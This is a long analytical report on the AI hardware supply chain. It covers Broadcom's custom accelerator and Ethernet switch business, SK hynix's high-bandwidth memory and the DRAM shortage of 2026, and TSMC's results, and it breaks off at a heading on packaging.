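The customer's engineers start from its own AI models and decide how many arithmetic units the chip needs, which number formats it should support and how much memory to put beside it. They write most of the logic for these parts and start on the compiler that will translate their programs for the chip.

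Broadcom then adds parts that few customers can design well. The most important are serialiser/deserialiser circuits (SerDes), which send data off the chip at very high speed over a few wires. Tan also named Broadcom's links between chips, its connections to HBM and its advanced packaging, which joins the processor and HBM into one part. Broadcom's engineers also do the physical design, deciding where billions of transistors and their wiring go and checking that signals arrive on time and that no part overheats.

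At tape-out, Broadcom sends the finished design to the foundry, normally TSMC. The first samples come back some months later, and the customer tests its software on them. If the samples have a fault that software can't work around, the engineers must correct the design and have the foundry make new ones, which is called a respin. Once the chip works, Broadcom orders the wafers, packaging materials and HBM, and delivers finished chips or, in some cases, whole racks.

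Google designed, built and installed its first TPU in 15 months. That chip was small and did only inference, and current projects take longer. Tan said that OpenAI had been working on custom chips for two or three years and Meta for three. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, shipped in the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026. Customers start work on the next chip before the current one is finished. By September, OpenAI's second chip was close to tape-out and its third was in development.

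If a project fails, both sides usually lose money. Customers typically pay an engineering fee in stages, which they lose if they cancel. Broadcom loses the chip sales from which it expected to earn most of its profit. It can lose more once production starts, because it has to order materials in advance for a chip that only one or two companies can use. Its inventory rose from $2.3 billion to $4.5 billion in the nine months to August 2026, according to Broadcom (2026). A large AI developer, though, would probably lose the most from a delay, because it would have to buy GPUs in the meantime, if it could get them.

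### How many chips justify the cost

A customer recovers the cost of a design when the savings on all its chips add up to the fixed cost:

number of chips needed = fixed cost ÷ saving per chip

There is no reliable public figure for the cost of a current design. The examples below assume $1 billion for a first custom accelerator, including its software, and $500 million for the extra engineering needed to replace Broadcom. They also assume that a GPU costs $40,000, close to HSBC's 2024 estimate for one GPU and its share of a rack, and that a custom chip costs half as much, as Tan claims, or $20,000. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) puts Broadcom's markup on the finished chips it supplies at 15–20%.

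| Decision | Fixed cost | Saving per custom chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace GPUs with a custom chip that does the same work | $1 billion | $20,000 | 50,000 |
| Replace GPUs with a custom chip that does 60% of the work | $1 billion | $4,000 | 250,000 |
| Stop paying Broadcom's markup, if it is 20% | $500 million | $3,333 | 150,000 |
| Stop paying Broadcom's markup, if it is 15% | $500 million | $2,609 | 192,000 |

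In the second row, each custom chip replaces $24,000 worth of GPU, so the saving falls by four-fifths and the number of chips needed rises fivefold. The result therefore depends heavily on how well the chip runs the customer's models, which nobody knows for certain when the project starts. The fixed cost also recurs with each new generation.

These numbers help explain why Broadcom has only six customers for custom accelerators. A company that needs 20,000 chips is better off buying or renting GPUs. Google needs millions, so it gains both from having its own chip and from cutting Broadcom's share of the price.

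### What each customer has committed to

Broadcom counted five customers for these chips in December 2025 and six by September 2026, and it has named four of them. The table separates signed commitments from Broadcom's own forecasts. Most of the sizes are in gigawatts, which measure the electrical power of the data centres that will hold the chips.

| Customer | Date | Size | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
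| Google | April 2026 | Future generations of TPUs, and networking parts until as late as 2031 | Signed agreements with no public quantity or price |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $10 billion of TPUs | Order |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | About 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from 2027 | Signed, but conditional |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | 5 gigawatts in 2027 and another 10 in 2028 | Broadcom's forecast, which includes the April agreement |
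| OpenAI | 2025 | 10 gigawatts by 2029 | Broadcom has called only 1.3 gigawatts, for 2027, a contractual commitment |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | More than 5 gigawatts in 2028 | Broadcom's forecast |
| Meta | April 2026 | Several generations of its MTIA chip, with 3 gigawatts by the end of 2028 | Announced partnership; the quantity is Broadcom's forecast |
| Unnamed | December 2025 | $1 billion, for delivery in late 2026 | Order |

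Broadcom disclosed the Google agreements and the condition on Anthropic's in a regulatory filing. Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google’s custom AI chips* (2026) noted that the companies had not disclosed financial terms. Tan has since said he expects to deliver tens of billions of dollars' worth of TPUs to Google each year. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the two orders, and the wording on OpenAI's commitment is from VectorShift's transcript of Broadcom's June 2026 results call. On that call, Broadcom also put its April agreement with Anthropic at 5 gigawatts, compared with about 3.5 in the filing.

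Tan expects Anthropic to be Broadcom's biggest customer for accelerators in 2027. Meta's first MTIA chips were for ranking and recommending posts and advertisements. Later versions are for generative AI, and Meta plans mass deployment of the MTIA 500 in late 2027, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

The forecasts in gigawatts are hard to reconcile with Broadcom's forecasts in dollars. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, added up the customers' plans on the September call and got about 10 gigawatts for fiscal 2027 and 20 for fiscal 2028. Broadcom expects about $345 billion of AI revenue over those two years, or $11.5 billion per gigawatt. But Tan said Broadcom earns $20–30 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, $345 billion would pay for only about 12 to 17 gigawatts. Tan attributed the gap to some data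 centres not being ready in time, and said deployments would be "somewhat less" than 30 gigawatts. By his own figures, they could be little more than half of that, so the gigawatt forecasts are better read as what customers would like to install.

Two of these customers, Anthropic and OpenAI, also need help to pay. In June 2026 Broadcom set up a financing programme with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, meant to fund more than 20 gigawatts for them by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion paid for 1 gigawatt for Anthropic. Outside investors own the equipment, and Broadcom may guarantee part of its later value. Broadcom would have to pay the difference if the chips were then worth less than the guaranteed amount.

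An analyst on the call put Broadcom's maximum exposure from that first deal at about $29 billion, and Amie Thuener, the chief financial officer, did not dispute the figure. That is more than the $24 billion in cash the company held in August. Thuener called the risk low and said Broadcom would judge each future deal separately. But the guarantees would come due in a slump in demand for AI, when Broadcom's chip sales would also be falling.

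### Ethernet switches for large clusters

Custom accelerators brought in 73% of Broadcom's AI revenue in the August quarter. Networking brought in the other 27%, about $4.5 billion. The main networking products are the Tomahawk switch chips, which read the address on each data packet and send it out through the right port. They use Ethernet, the open standard that also connects office computers.

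If each accelerator in a cluster has one link of 800 gigabits a second, a single Tomahawk 6 switch chip, which handles about 100 terabits a second, can connect 128 accelerators. A larger cluster needs two layers of switches. Each lower switch uses 64 ports for accelerators and 64 for links to the upper layer, with one link to each of 64 upper switches. Each upper switch has 128 ports, so it can connect to 128 lower switches. The whole network connects 128 × 64 = 8,192 accelerators at full speed and uses 192 switch chips.

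A switch chip with half the capacity would have 64 ports, and the same arrangement would connect only 2,048 accelerators. Doubling the chip's capacity quadruples the size of the largest two-layer cluster. A larger cluster needs a third layer, which adds delay, power use and many more optical cables, so customers want each new generation quickly. Broadcom has already taped out the Tomahawk 7, which has twice the capacity of the Tomahawk 6 and would raise the limit in this example to 32,768 accelerators.

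These switches mostly carry traffic between racks. Inside a rack, Nvidia uses its own NVLink, and Broadcom's alternative is the Tomahawk Ultra, an Ethernet chip with shorter delays, which customers began to install in the second half of 2026. Any supplier can build equipment for Ethernet, so a customer can combine accelerators from several companies on one network. Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's chip business, said that even large cloud companies that don't buy its accelerators use the Tomahawk 6. Broadcom can therefore earn money from GPU clusters too.

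### Revenue, margins and software

Broadcom's revenue in the quarter ended 2 August 2026 was $29.6 billion, up 86% from a year earlier. More than half of that revenue came from AI chips.

| Part of the business | Revenue | Share of total | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators and networking | $16.7 billion | 56% | 221% |
| Other chips | $4.2 billion | 14% | 5% |
| Software | $8.8 billion | 30% | 29% |

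The software business is largely VMware, which Broadcom bought in 2023. VMware's main product lets one physical server work as several virtual ones, and companies use it to manage their own data centres. Software has a gross margin of 94%, against 67% for chips. Thuener gave operating margins of 84% for software and 61% for chips. At those margins, software made about $7.4 billion of the quarter's $20.1 billion operating profit, or 37% of the profit on 30% of the revenue.

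These profit figures leave out share-based pay and the accounting cost of past acquisitions, each about $2 billion in the quarter. Under standard accounting rules, Broadcom's operating profit was $16.0 billion, or 54% of revenue instead of 68%.

Broadcom's chip margin is 67%, compared with about 75% for Nvidia as a whole. Part of what a customer saves by ordering its own chip is profit that Nvidia would have made. Custom accelerators probably earn less than 67%, since Thuener attributed the decline in Broadcom's overall gross margin to their growing share of sales and the memory they contain. The overall margin was 78% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025, and the company expected it to be 73% a year later. Tan asks investors to watch the operating margin instead of the gross margin. The operating margin has held up because sales have grown much faster than spending on staff and research.

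Broadcom forecast revenue of $34.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 1 November, including $21.7 billion from AI chips, and will report the results on 9 December 2026. That would bring AI revenue for the fiscal year to $58 billion, and the company expects about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in 2028, as Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* also reported. Some analysts considered even this outlook cautious, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Tan said Broadcom had secured supplies for both years and that demand was higher still.

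### Whether customers could leave Broadcom

For years, Google has wanted to pay Broadcom less. In 2023, Ma, Gardizy and Victor reported in *To Reduce AI Costs, Google Wants to Ditch Broadcom* that Google executives had discussed dropping Broadcom as early as 2027. Google has instead signed a new long-term agreement with Broadcom and given part of the work to MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer best known for phone processors.

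MediaTek's share is growing. By December 2025 it had reportedly won orders for two TPU versions, and TSMC was planning to increase its advanced-packaging capacity for MediaTek's Google projects more than sevenfold by 2027 (TrendForce, *MediaTek Reportedly Secures Google v7e, v8e TPU Orders*, 2025). In April 2026 Google presented two new chips, the TPU 8t and the TPU 8i (Nusca, *Google rolls out its latest custom AI chips*, 2026). MediaTek is Google's partner on the 8t and Broadcom on the 8i. Counterpoint Research expects MediaTek to supply 26% of all custom AI server chips by 2028, second to Broadcom.

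Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who surveys chip suppliers, reported in May 2026 that Google was trying to buy wafers directly from TSMC, which would cut out MediaTek's margin as well (Wallstreetcn's *Will Google's New TPU Orders Flow to Intel?* (2026)). In June Kuo named MediaTek as the only development partner for an upgraded version of the next TPU, according to Asianet Newsable. Kuo's most serious report for Broadcom, on 20 November, was that Google had cut its planned 2027 shipments of the 8i family by about a million chips, or 20% (Eastmoney's *郭明錤：谷歌已削减了2027年博通设计的TPU 8i系列出货量约100万台* (2026)). At the assumed price of $20,000, a million chips would be worth $20 billion, about a sixth of Broadcom's AI forecast for fiscal 2027. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic or another customer bought the chips instead. These are one analyst's findings, and Google has not published its orders.

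Tan replies that the work is harder than it looks. He said in September that Broadcom was already shipping the 8i while MediaTek had yet to ship the 8t, although the 8t project had started earlier, and that Broadcom had consistently taken TPUs into production without a respin. This is evidence of skill, but it is a single comparison between two different chips, and MediaTek should improve with practice. Morgan Stanley judged in July that investors were worrying too much about MediaTek, after Broadcom's shares had fallen 20% from their record (TechNews' *博通從史高摔 2 成 大摩：聯發科搶食 TPU 疑慮過頭* (2026)).

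Other customers have alternatives too. Marvell, a US company, is another large supplier of custom AI chips. A large cloud company can also do much of the design itself, as Amazon does for its Trainium accelerators through its subsidiary Annapurna Labs. In September OpenAI disclosed a chip partnership with Samsung, and Broadcom's shares fell. Ehsan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* that it was unclear whether Samsung had taken any work from Broadcom.

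Google looks unlikely to leave Broadcom suddenly before 2029, because its chips for the next two years are already in production or development. Broadcom could more plausibly lose Google's business gradually. Its forecasts could still hold if that happened, because they rely mainly on Anthropic and OpenAI, which Tan expects to be Broadcom's two largest accelerator customers in 2028. Unlike Google, which can pay for its chips out of its own profits, Anthropic and OpenAI still depend on outside investors, and Broadcom has begun to guarantee part of that financing.

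## SK hynix: high-bandwidth memory

Nearly all the accelerators that Nvidia and Broadcom supply to data centres need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. SK hynix, based in Icheon, South Korea, developed the first HBM jointly with AMD and earned half of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Its record profits later that year came mostly from ordinary DRAM, which had become scarce partly because memory companies had moved factory capacity to HBM.

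### Why memory speed limits AI

An AI model handles a request in two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the accelerator processes the whole prompt at once, so it can use each weight it fetches from memory for every token of the prompt. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and has to fetch the weights again for each one. For Qwen3, a Chinese language model, decode needs roughly 100 times as much data per calculation as prefill, according to *FengHuang* (2025).

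Take a model with 70 billion one-byte weights on an accelerator whose memory delivers 8 terabytes a second, about the speed of Nvidia's B200. Reading all the weights for each token limits one user to:

8,000 gigabytes a second ÷ 70 gigabytes per token = about 114 tokens a second

Real chips often fall well short of this limit. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested models of 7–8 billion weights with one user at a time. The H100 reached 27% of its peak memory speed, while the L4, a much slower Nvidia GPU, reached 81%. Other delays evidently take up a larger share of the time on a faster chip. They probably matter less for a 70-gigabyte model, because reading its weights takes longer.

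Users in the same batch share each read of the weights, but each also has a key-value (KV) cache, which holds intermediate results for every token of the conversation so far. The accelerator has to read each cache separately at every step. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put the cache of Meta's Llama 3 70B at 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for one of about 128,000. With caches of that size, the limits for the 70-gigabyte model are:

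| Users | Length of each conversation | Data read per step | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very short | 70 gigabytes | 114 | 114 |
| 32 | 4,000 tokens | 113 gigabytes | 71 | About 2,270 |
| 1 | 128,000 tokens | 113 gigabytes | 71 | 71 |

Running 32 short conversations at once raises the accelerator's total output about twentyfold, although each user's answer arrives more slowly. A single very long conversation needs as much cache as all 32 short ones. Operators therefore gain less from sharing an accelerator among users when those users give a model long documents or have it work on long tasks.

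Chip designers have also improved arithmetic much faster than memory. Between 2012 and 2022, Nvidia's GPUs became 80 times as fast at 64-bit arithmetic, but their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold (Ma and Patterson, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, 2026).

### How SK hynix builds a stack

HBM gets most of its speed from more connections. A DDR5 module, the kind of DRAM used in servers, sends data over 64 connections, while an HBM4 stack has 2,048. If each connection carries 6.4 gigabits a second, the module delivers about 51 gigabytes a second and the stack 1,638, or 32 times as much. A normal circuit board has no room for so many wires, so HBM has to sit right next to the accelerator, on a piece of silicon with much finer wiring.

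ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes the main steps:

1. SK hynix etches narrow holes into wafers of DRAM chips and fills them with copper. These vertical connections are through-silicon vias (TSVs), and HBM4 has more than 20,000 of them.
2. It thins the wafers from the back. The DRAM chips in a 16-layer HBM4 stack are only 30 micrometres thick, according to TrendForce, which is less than half the width of a typical human hair.
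3. It cuts out the chips and stacks them on a base chip, which passes data between the DRAM and the accelerator. Tiny metal bumps connect each chip to the one below.
4. It bonds the chips, fills the gaps between them and tests the finished stack.
5. A packaging company, usually TSMC, mounts several stacks and the accelerator on a silicon interposer, the piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them.

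An HBM4 stack can be at most 775 micrometres tall. Sixteen DRAM chips take up 480 of those, which leaves 295 for the base chip, the bumps and the protective material.

Taller stacks are harder to make because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If SK hynix added each DRAM chip successfully 99% of the time, 89% of its 12-layer stacks and 85% of its 16-layer stacks would work. Lowering that success rate by one percentage point, to 98%, would reduce those yields to 78% and 72%. The company keeps its real yields confidential.

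### HBM3E and HBM4

A stack's bandwidth is the number of connections multiplied by the speed of each, divided by eight to turn bits into bytes:

HBM3E: 1,024 × 9.8 gigabits a second ÷ 8 = 1,254 gigabytes a second

HBM4: 2,048 × 8 gigabits a second ÷ 8 = 2,048 gigabytes a second, or about 2 terabytes

| | HBM3E | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Year introduced | 2023 | 2026 |
| Connections | 1,024 | 2,048 |
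| Top speed of each connection | 9.8 gigabits a second | 8 in the industry standard, over 10 in SK hynix's version |
| Bandwidth of one stack | 1.25 terabytes a second | 2.05 terabytes a second at the standard speed |
| Maximum number of DRAM chips | 16 | 16 |
| Maximum capacity | 48 gigabytes | 64 gigabytes |
| Nvidia GPUs that use it | Blackwell | Rubin |

The figures are from Ma and Patterson, except the speed of SK hynix's HBM4, which comes from a company announcement that DIGITIMES carried. SK hynix also said that its HBM4 was over 40% more power-efficient than the previous generation.

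Nvidia needs HBM4 to run faster than the standard requires. A Rubin GPU has eight stacks with a combined bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second, or 2.75 per stack. Each connection must therefore carry about 10.7 gigabits a second, a third more than the standard. SK hynix had trouble getting HBM4's signals right and later lost some of its lead as a result.

### Why SK hynix led

AMD started its HBM project in 2007 to gain a larger share of the gaming GPU market. Nobody was designing GPUs for AI at the time, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *How HBM split the paths of Samsung, AMD and SK hynix* (2025). *AMD Dives Deep On High Bandwidth Memory* (Smith, 2015) dates the announcement of AMD's joint work with Hynix, as SK hynix was then named, to 2011. SK hynix presented the first HBM chip in 2013. In 2015 AMD launched the first GPUs to use HBM, the Radeon R9 Fury line, with up to 4 gigabytes of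 it. AMD said the development had taken eight years.

HBM was expensive, and few data-centre customers wanted it. SK hynix also fell behind Samsung in the second generation. Its executives debated whether to stop development, two of them later recalled in Asharq Al-Awsat's *How SK Hynix’s Bet on a Niche Memory Chip*. Shim Dae-yong, who led HBM development at the time, said they decided to invest more because they expected demand from Nvidia to grow.

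In 2019 SK hynix switched to bonding the chips with mass reflow-moulded underfill (MR-MUF), which melts the solder bumps of the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with liquid epoxy. The usual method puts a film between the chips and joins them with heat and pressure, which can warp or crack very thin silicon. SK hynix says the switch made its third-generation HBM 36% better at removing heat than its second. Heat is a serious problem in a tall stack because the inner chips have no direct way to shed it.

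SK hynix has an interest in praising its own method, but Ray Wang, an analyst at the Futurum Group, also told Davies (2025) that early adoption of MR-MUF was key to the company's success. He said Samsung and Micron had used an inferior process with a higher failure rate. If he is right, SK hynix got more working stacks from the same number of DRAM chips and could deliver more when demand jumped after ChatGPT's release in 2022.

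SK hynix became Nvidia's main HBM supplier. Nvidia tests each supplier's memory before using it in a new GPU, so early approval brings large orders and the production experience needed to improve yields. But a supplier can lose this advantage with each new generation, because Nvidia has to approve the memory again.

This may have happened with HBM4. SK hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 58% in the first quarter of 2026 to 50% in the second, while Samsung's rose from 21% to 33%, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) also gave 33% for Samsung. TrendForce said in June that the problem with HBM4's signals had delayed customer approval and pushed full production into the third quarter.

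The investment firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung took the lead in that quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue against SK hynix's $7.6 billion. Bernstein worked from regional export statistics, so the estimate is rough. For 2027, UBS expects a near tie, with Samsung supplying 41% of HBM by memory capacity and SK hynix 39%.

### How HBM made ordinary memory scarce

Memory companies can use the same wafers and much of the same equipment for HBM and ordinary DRAM. But HBM needs extra chip area for its vertical connections, and stacking ruins some chips. Micron said in 2024 that HBM3E took about three times as many wafers as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits.

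Suppose a factory processes 100,000 wafers a month and moves 20,000 of them to HBM. Its output of ordinary DRAM falls by 20%. At Micron's ratio, the HBM replaces only a third of the lost bits, so the factory's total memory output falls by 13%.

Analysts were warning in October 2025 that the shift to AI memory could cause a shortage of ordinary chips, according to The Star's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix offers bullish outlook after record quarterly profit* (2025). That month, OpenAI signed a letter of intent for HBM for its Stargate data centres. SK hynix said the request was more than twice the world's HBM capacity at the time, as The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025) reported. The letter doesn't oblige OpenAI to buy that much, but the request shows how far demand could exceed supply.

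Demand for ordinary DRAM rose as well. Counterpoint attributes this to AI agents, which need more CPUs. The firm estimates that AI data centres used to have four GPUs for every CPU and now have two, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). In Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, the ordinary DRAM attached to each CPU nearly tripled from the previous generation, to 1.5 terabytes.

Counterpoint put worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier, although the industry shipped only about 4% more bits. The average price per bit was therefore about 4.5 times as high, at $1.90 per gigabit. At that price, the memory in a 64-gigabyte server module costs about $970, compared with about $215 a year earlier.

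HBM revenue nearly doubled over the year, while revenue from DDR memory, the main kind of ordinary DRAM, grew sixfold. HBM probably helped start the shortage, but demand for ordinary server memory seems to have contributed more to how far prices rose in 2026.

SK hynix's focus on HBM held it back for a time. Ordinary DRAM prices rose much faster than HBM prices in the second quarter, and the company's share of all DRAM revenue fell by four percentage points to 25%, according to 钛媒体's *机构：美光DRAM市场份额紧追SK海力士，位列第三*. S&P Global (2026) noted that SK hynix's revenue that quarter was slightly below forecasts because of its DRAM business. The company then benefited from a delay to HBM4, during which it used some of the capacity for ordinary DRAM, according to TrendForce.

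SK hynix's DRAM revenue grew faster than Samsung's or Micron's in the third quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). It rose 43% from the previous quarter to $55.3 billion, 박 reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (2026). North American cloud companies had ordered more server memory even after agreeing to long-term contracts.

### An operating margin of 80%

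SK hynix's revenue passed 100 trillion won for the first time in the quarter that ended in September 2026, according to SK hynix (2026). Its operating profit was 80% of that revenue, compared with 67% for Nvidia in the quarter to October.

| July to September | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 24.4 trillion won | 104.6 trillion won (about $79 billion) |
| Operating costs | 13.0 trillion won | 21.3 trillion won |
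| Operating profit | 11.4 trillion won | 83.3 trillion won |
| Operating margin | 47% | 80% |

Revenue rose by 80 trillion won and costs by 8 trillion, so about 90% of the additional revenue became profit. A price rise has this effect because it increases revenue without adding much to the cost of running existing factories.

Bernstein estimates HBM revenue at $7.6 billion, only about a tenth of the quarter's total. Even if the true figure were twice as high, ordinary DRAM and flash memory (which keeps data without power) would have brought in about four-fifths of revenue.

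Net profit was much lower, at 39.8 trillion won, down 58% from the previous quarter, according to Telecompaper's *SK Hynix posts record operating profit on AI demand* (2026). Net profit also reflects taxes and gains or losses on investments, so operating profit is a better guide to the memory business. SK hynix holds a stake in Kioxia, a Japanese flash memory maker, and changes in the stake's value probably explain part of the fall.

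SK hynix ended September with 98.7 trillion won more cash than debt, according to 杨 (2026), in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*. It plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026 through dividends and share buybacks, as Nam (2026) reported in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*.

### From near-bankruptcy to $1 trillion

Hyundai Group founded the company in 1983 as Hyundai Electronics, and by the 1990s it was one of the world's largest DRAM makers. It had borrowed heavily to expand, and falling memory prices and the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 left it unable to pay its debts. It took the name Hynix in 2001 and survived through bailouts by its creditors, according to الاقتصادية's *كيف أصبحت "إس كيه هاينكس" الكورية شركة بتريليون دولار؟* (2026). A plan to sell the company to Micron failed in 2002.

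Hynix had only recently left its creditors' supervision when AMD began the HBM project. SK Group, a South Korean conglomerate with energy and telecoms businesses, bought a controlling stake from the creditors in 2012 and renamed the company SK hynix. The new owner had the money to keep investing when memory prices fell. SK hynix still lost about 9 trillion won in 2023 after demand for phones and computers weakened, according to Jon Peddie Research's *SK Hynix bets HBM wins Nvidia jackpot*.

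Three years later, on 27 May 2026, the company passed $1 trillion in market value. On 22 June it overtook Samsung, closing with a market value of 2,080 trillion won. The Business Times reported that SK hynix's shares had risen more than 340% since the start of the year. *SK Hynix overtakes Samsung as Korea's most valuable company* (Stan, 2026) reports that Samsung had held first place in South Korea since November 2000. The comparison covers only common shares. Including its preferred shares, worth about 180 trillion won, Samsung was still the larger company.

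SK hynix began trading on Nasdaq on 10 July, after selling ADRs worth about $26.5 billion. By 14 July, Samsung was also ahead of SK hynix again in the market value of its common shares.

### Will the shortage end in another glut?

Memory companies have usually responded to high prices by building factories, which take years to complete. The factories open at about the same time, often after demand has slowed. Chips from different suppliers are largely interchangeable, and a finished factory costs a lot even when idle, so the companies keep producing and cut prices. After the 2017–2018 boom in server memory, SK hynix's annual operating profit fell 87%, from 20.8 trillion won to 2.7 trillion.

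Memory makers are again planning to expand. Samsung and SK hynix have each announced two more factories in South Korea, in which together they would invest up to 800 trillion won, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. Micron plans to invest $250 billion in the United States by 2035. ChangXin Memory Technologies, a Chinese company that was too small to matter in the last two slumps, had 9% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

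SK hynix argued in October 2025 that this boom differed from the one eight years earlier because DRAM makers could no longer increase supply so easily, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). It has since signed long-term agreements, usually for five years, with 14 major customers, covering more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business*, concluded that the old cycle was giving way, at least for now.

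How much protection these agreements offer depends on their prices. Suppose market prices fall by half while the volumes and costs of the latest quarter stay the same:

| | Revenue | Operating profit | Fall in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest quarter | 104.6 trillion won | 83.3 trillion won | – |
| All prices fall by half | 52.3 trillion won | 31.0 trillion won | 63% |
| Half of sales keep their contract prices | 78.5 trillion won | 57.2 trillion won | 31% |

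Fixed prices would halve the damage. If an agreement fixes only the quantity and lets the price follow the market, SK hynix's results would be close to those in the second row. 박 reported that about half of all DRAM purchases are now under agreements with a maximum price, which helps customers when prices rise but doesn't protect the supplier when they fall. SK hynix has not published its full terms, so outsiders can't tell whether its agreements also guarantee a minimum price.

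The agreements may also be hard to enforce in a slump. A cloud company with too much memory could ask to delay deliveries, and SK hynix would be reluctant to sue a customer whose next order it needed. The largest customers would probably ask at the same time, because weaker demand for AI would affect them all.

A glut before 2028 looks unlikely. Counterpoint expects that most of the new factories won't start production until then, and the International Energy Agency, which Patel and Singh cite, expects HBM to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027. SK hynix's forecast of a shortage until 2030 is less certain, since it depends on AI spending continuing to grow after the new factories open. The agreements will probably make the next fall in profits slower and smaller, but they cover too little of the company's output to prevent one.

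Investors also seemed to expect a fall. On 21 September 2026, SK hynix was worth only about four times its annualized third-quarter operating profit.

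## TSMC, Samsung and Micron: the other chipmakers above $1 trillion

SK hynix's memory stacks must be joined to a processor before a data centre can use them. TSMC, based in Hsinchu, Taiwan, usually does this and makes the processor too. It designs no chips of its own, so it doesn't compete with its customers. Samsung and Micron are SK hynix's two main rivals in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but HBM was only part of the reason they passed $1 trillion.

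### Why TSMC earns money from every kind of accelerator

TSMC makes Nvidia's GPUs, AMD's GPUs and server processors, and the TPUs that Google develops with Broadcom and MediaTek. It already had about 90% of advanced chip manufacturing in late 2024. Its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that GPUs, CPUs and custom accelerators all came to TSMC and used the same advanced processes. TSMC works with its customers on how to divide the wafers among them.

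TSMC charges for wafers and packaging and takes no share of the finished chip's price. If a cloud company replaces a $40,000 Nvidia GPU with a $20,000 custom chip that contains about the same area of silicon, Nvidia loses the sale, but TSMC's revenue hardly changes because most of the saving comes out of Nvidia's margin. TSMC loses only if the customer goes to another foundry or buys fewer chips overall.

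TSMC therefore worries less about which chip will win than about how much to build. Wei said he believed each customer's forecast but not their total. Several customers probably expect to win the same business. TSMC checks the progress of the data centres, including the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips won't sit in storage. Mistakes are hard to correct, since it takes more than five years to develop a process, build the factories and reach high volume.

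### TSMC's results and spending

TSMC's net profit rose 68.7% to a record in the third quarter of 2026. Euronews' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) attributes the rise to demand for AI hardware. The 2026 figures below are from Nordqvist's *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (2026) and 郑's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026). Most of the 2025 figures are from Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

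| July to September | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $33.1 billion | $46.7 billion |
| High-performance computing | 57% of revenue, or $18.9 billion | 68% of revenue, or $31.8 billion |
| Everything else | $14.2 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Operating margin | 50.6% | 58.7% |
| Capital spending | $9.7 billion | $13.8 billion |

High-performance computing accounted for about 95% of the growth. The category is wider than AI, as Nordqvist noted, and includes processors for personal computers. TSMC put AI accelerators at a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue. In January 2026 the company expected these sales to grow by somewhat more than half each year, which would bring them to about a fifth of revenue in 2026. Wei said in July that growth would be stronger but gave no number. The accelerator figure excludes the CPUs and network chips in AI servers, so the full AI share must lie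 between a fifth and two-thirds of revenue.

TSMC plans capital spending of $60–64 billion for 2026, more than a third of its expected revenue. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so to reach even the lower figure it would have to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, 40% more than in the third. TSMC says 70–80% of the budget is for advanced processes. Wallstreetcn reported in October that analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expected $75 billion on average for 2027, while UBS forecast $90 billion.

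Much of the money goes to Taiwan, where TSMC plans 13 plants over the next several years. This concentration is a serious risk for nearly every company on the list. China claims Taiwan, and a blockade could stop production for Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom at the same time. TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, but factories abroad cost more to run. TSMC expects them to lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and by three to four later.

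TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter, well below the memory companies', although TSMC has fewer serious competitors than they do. Wei joked in July that he was jealous, then said that TSMC's customers couldn't survive the sort of four- or fivefold price increase seen in memory. This restraint on pricing has limited TSMC's profits during the shortage, but it should give customers less reason to leave when the shortage ends.

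TSMC appears to have become more assertive. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that supply-chain sources heard the company claim bargaining power more openly in its October results call. Tesla and SpaceX have started a chip factory project, Terafab. Wei said TSMC was discussing whether it could use the project's capacity, but insisted that TSMC would have to run any such plant.

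### How TSMC joins an accelerator to its memory

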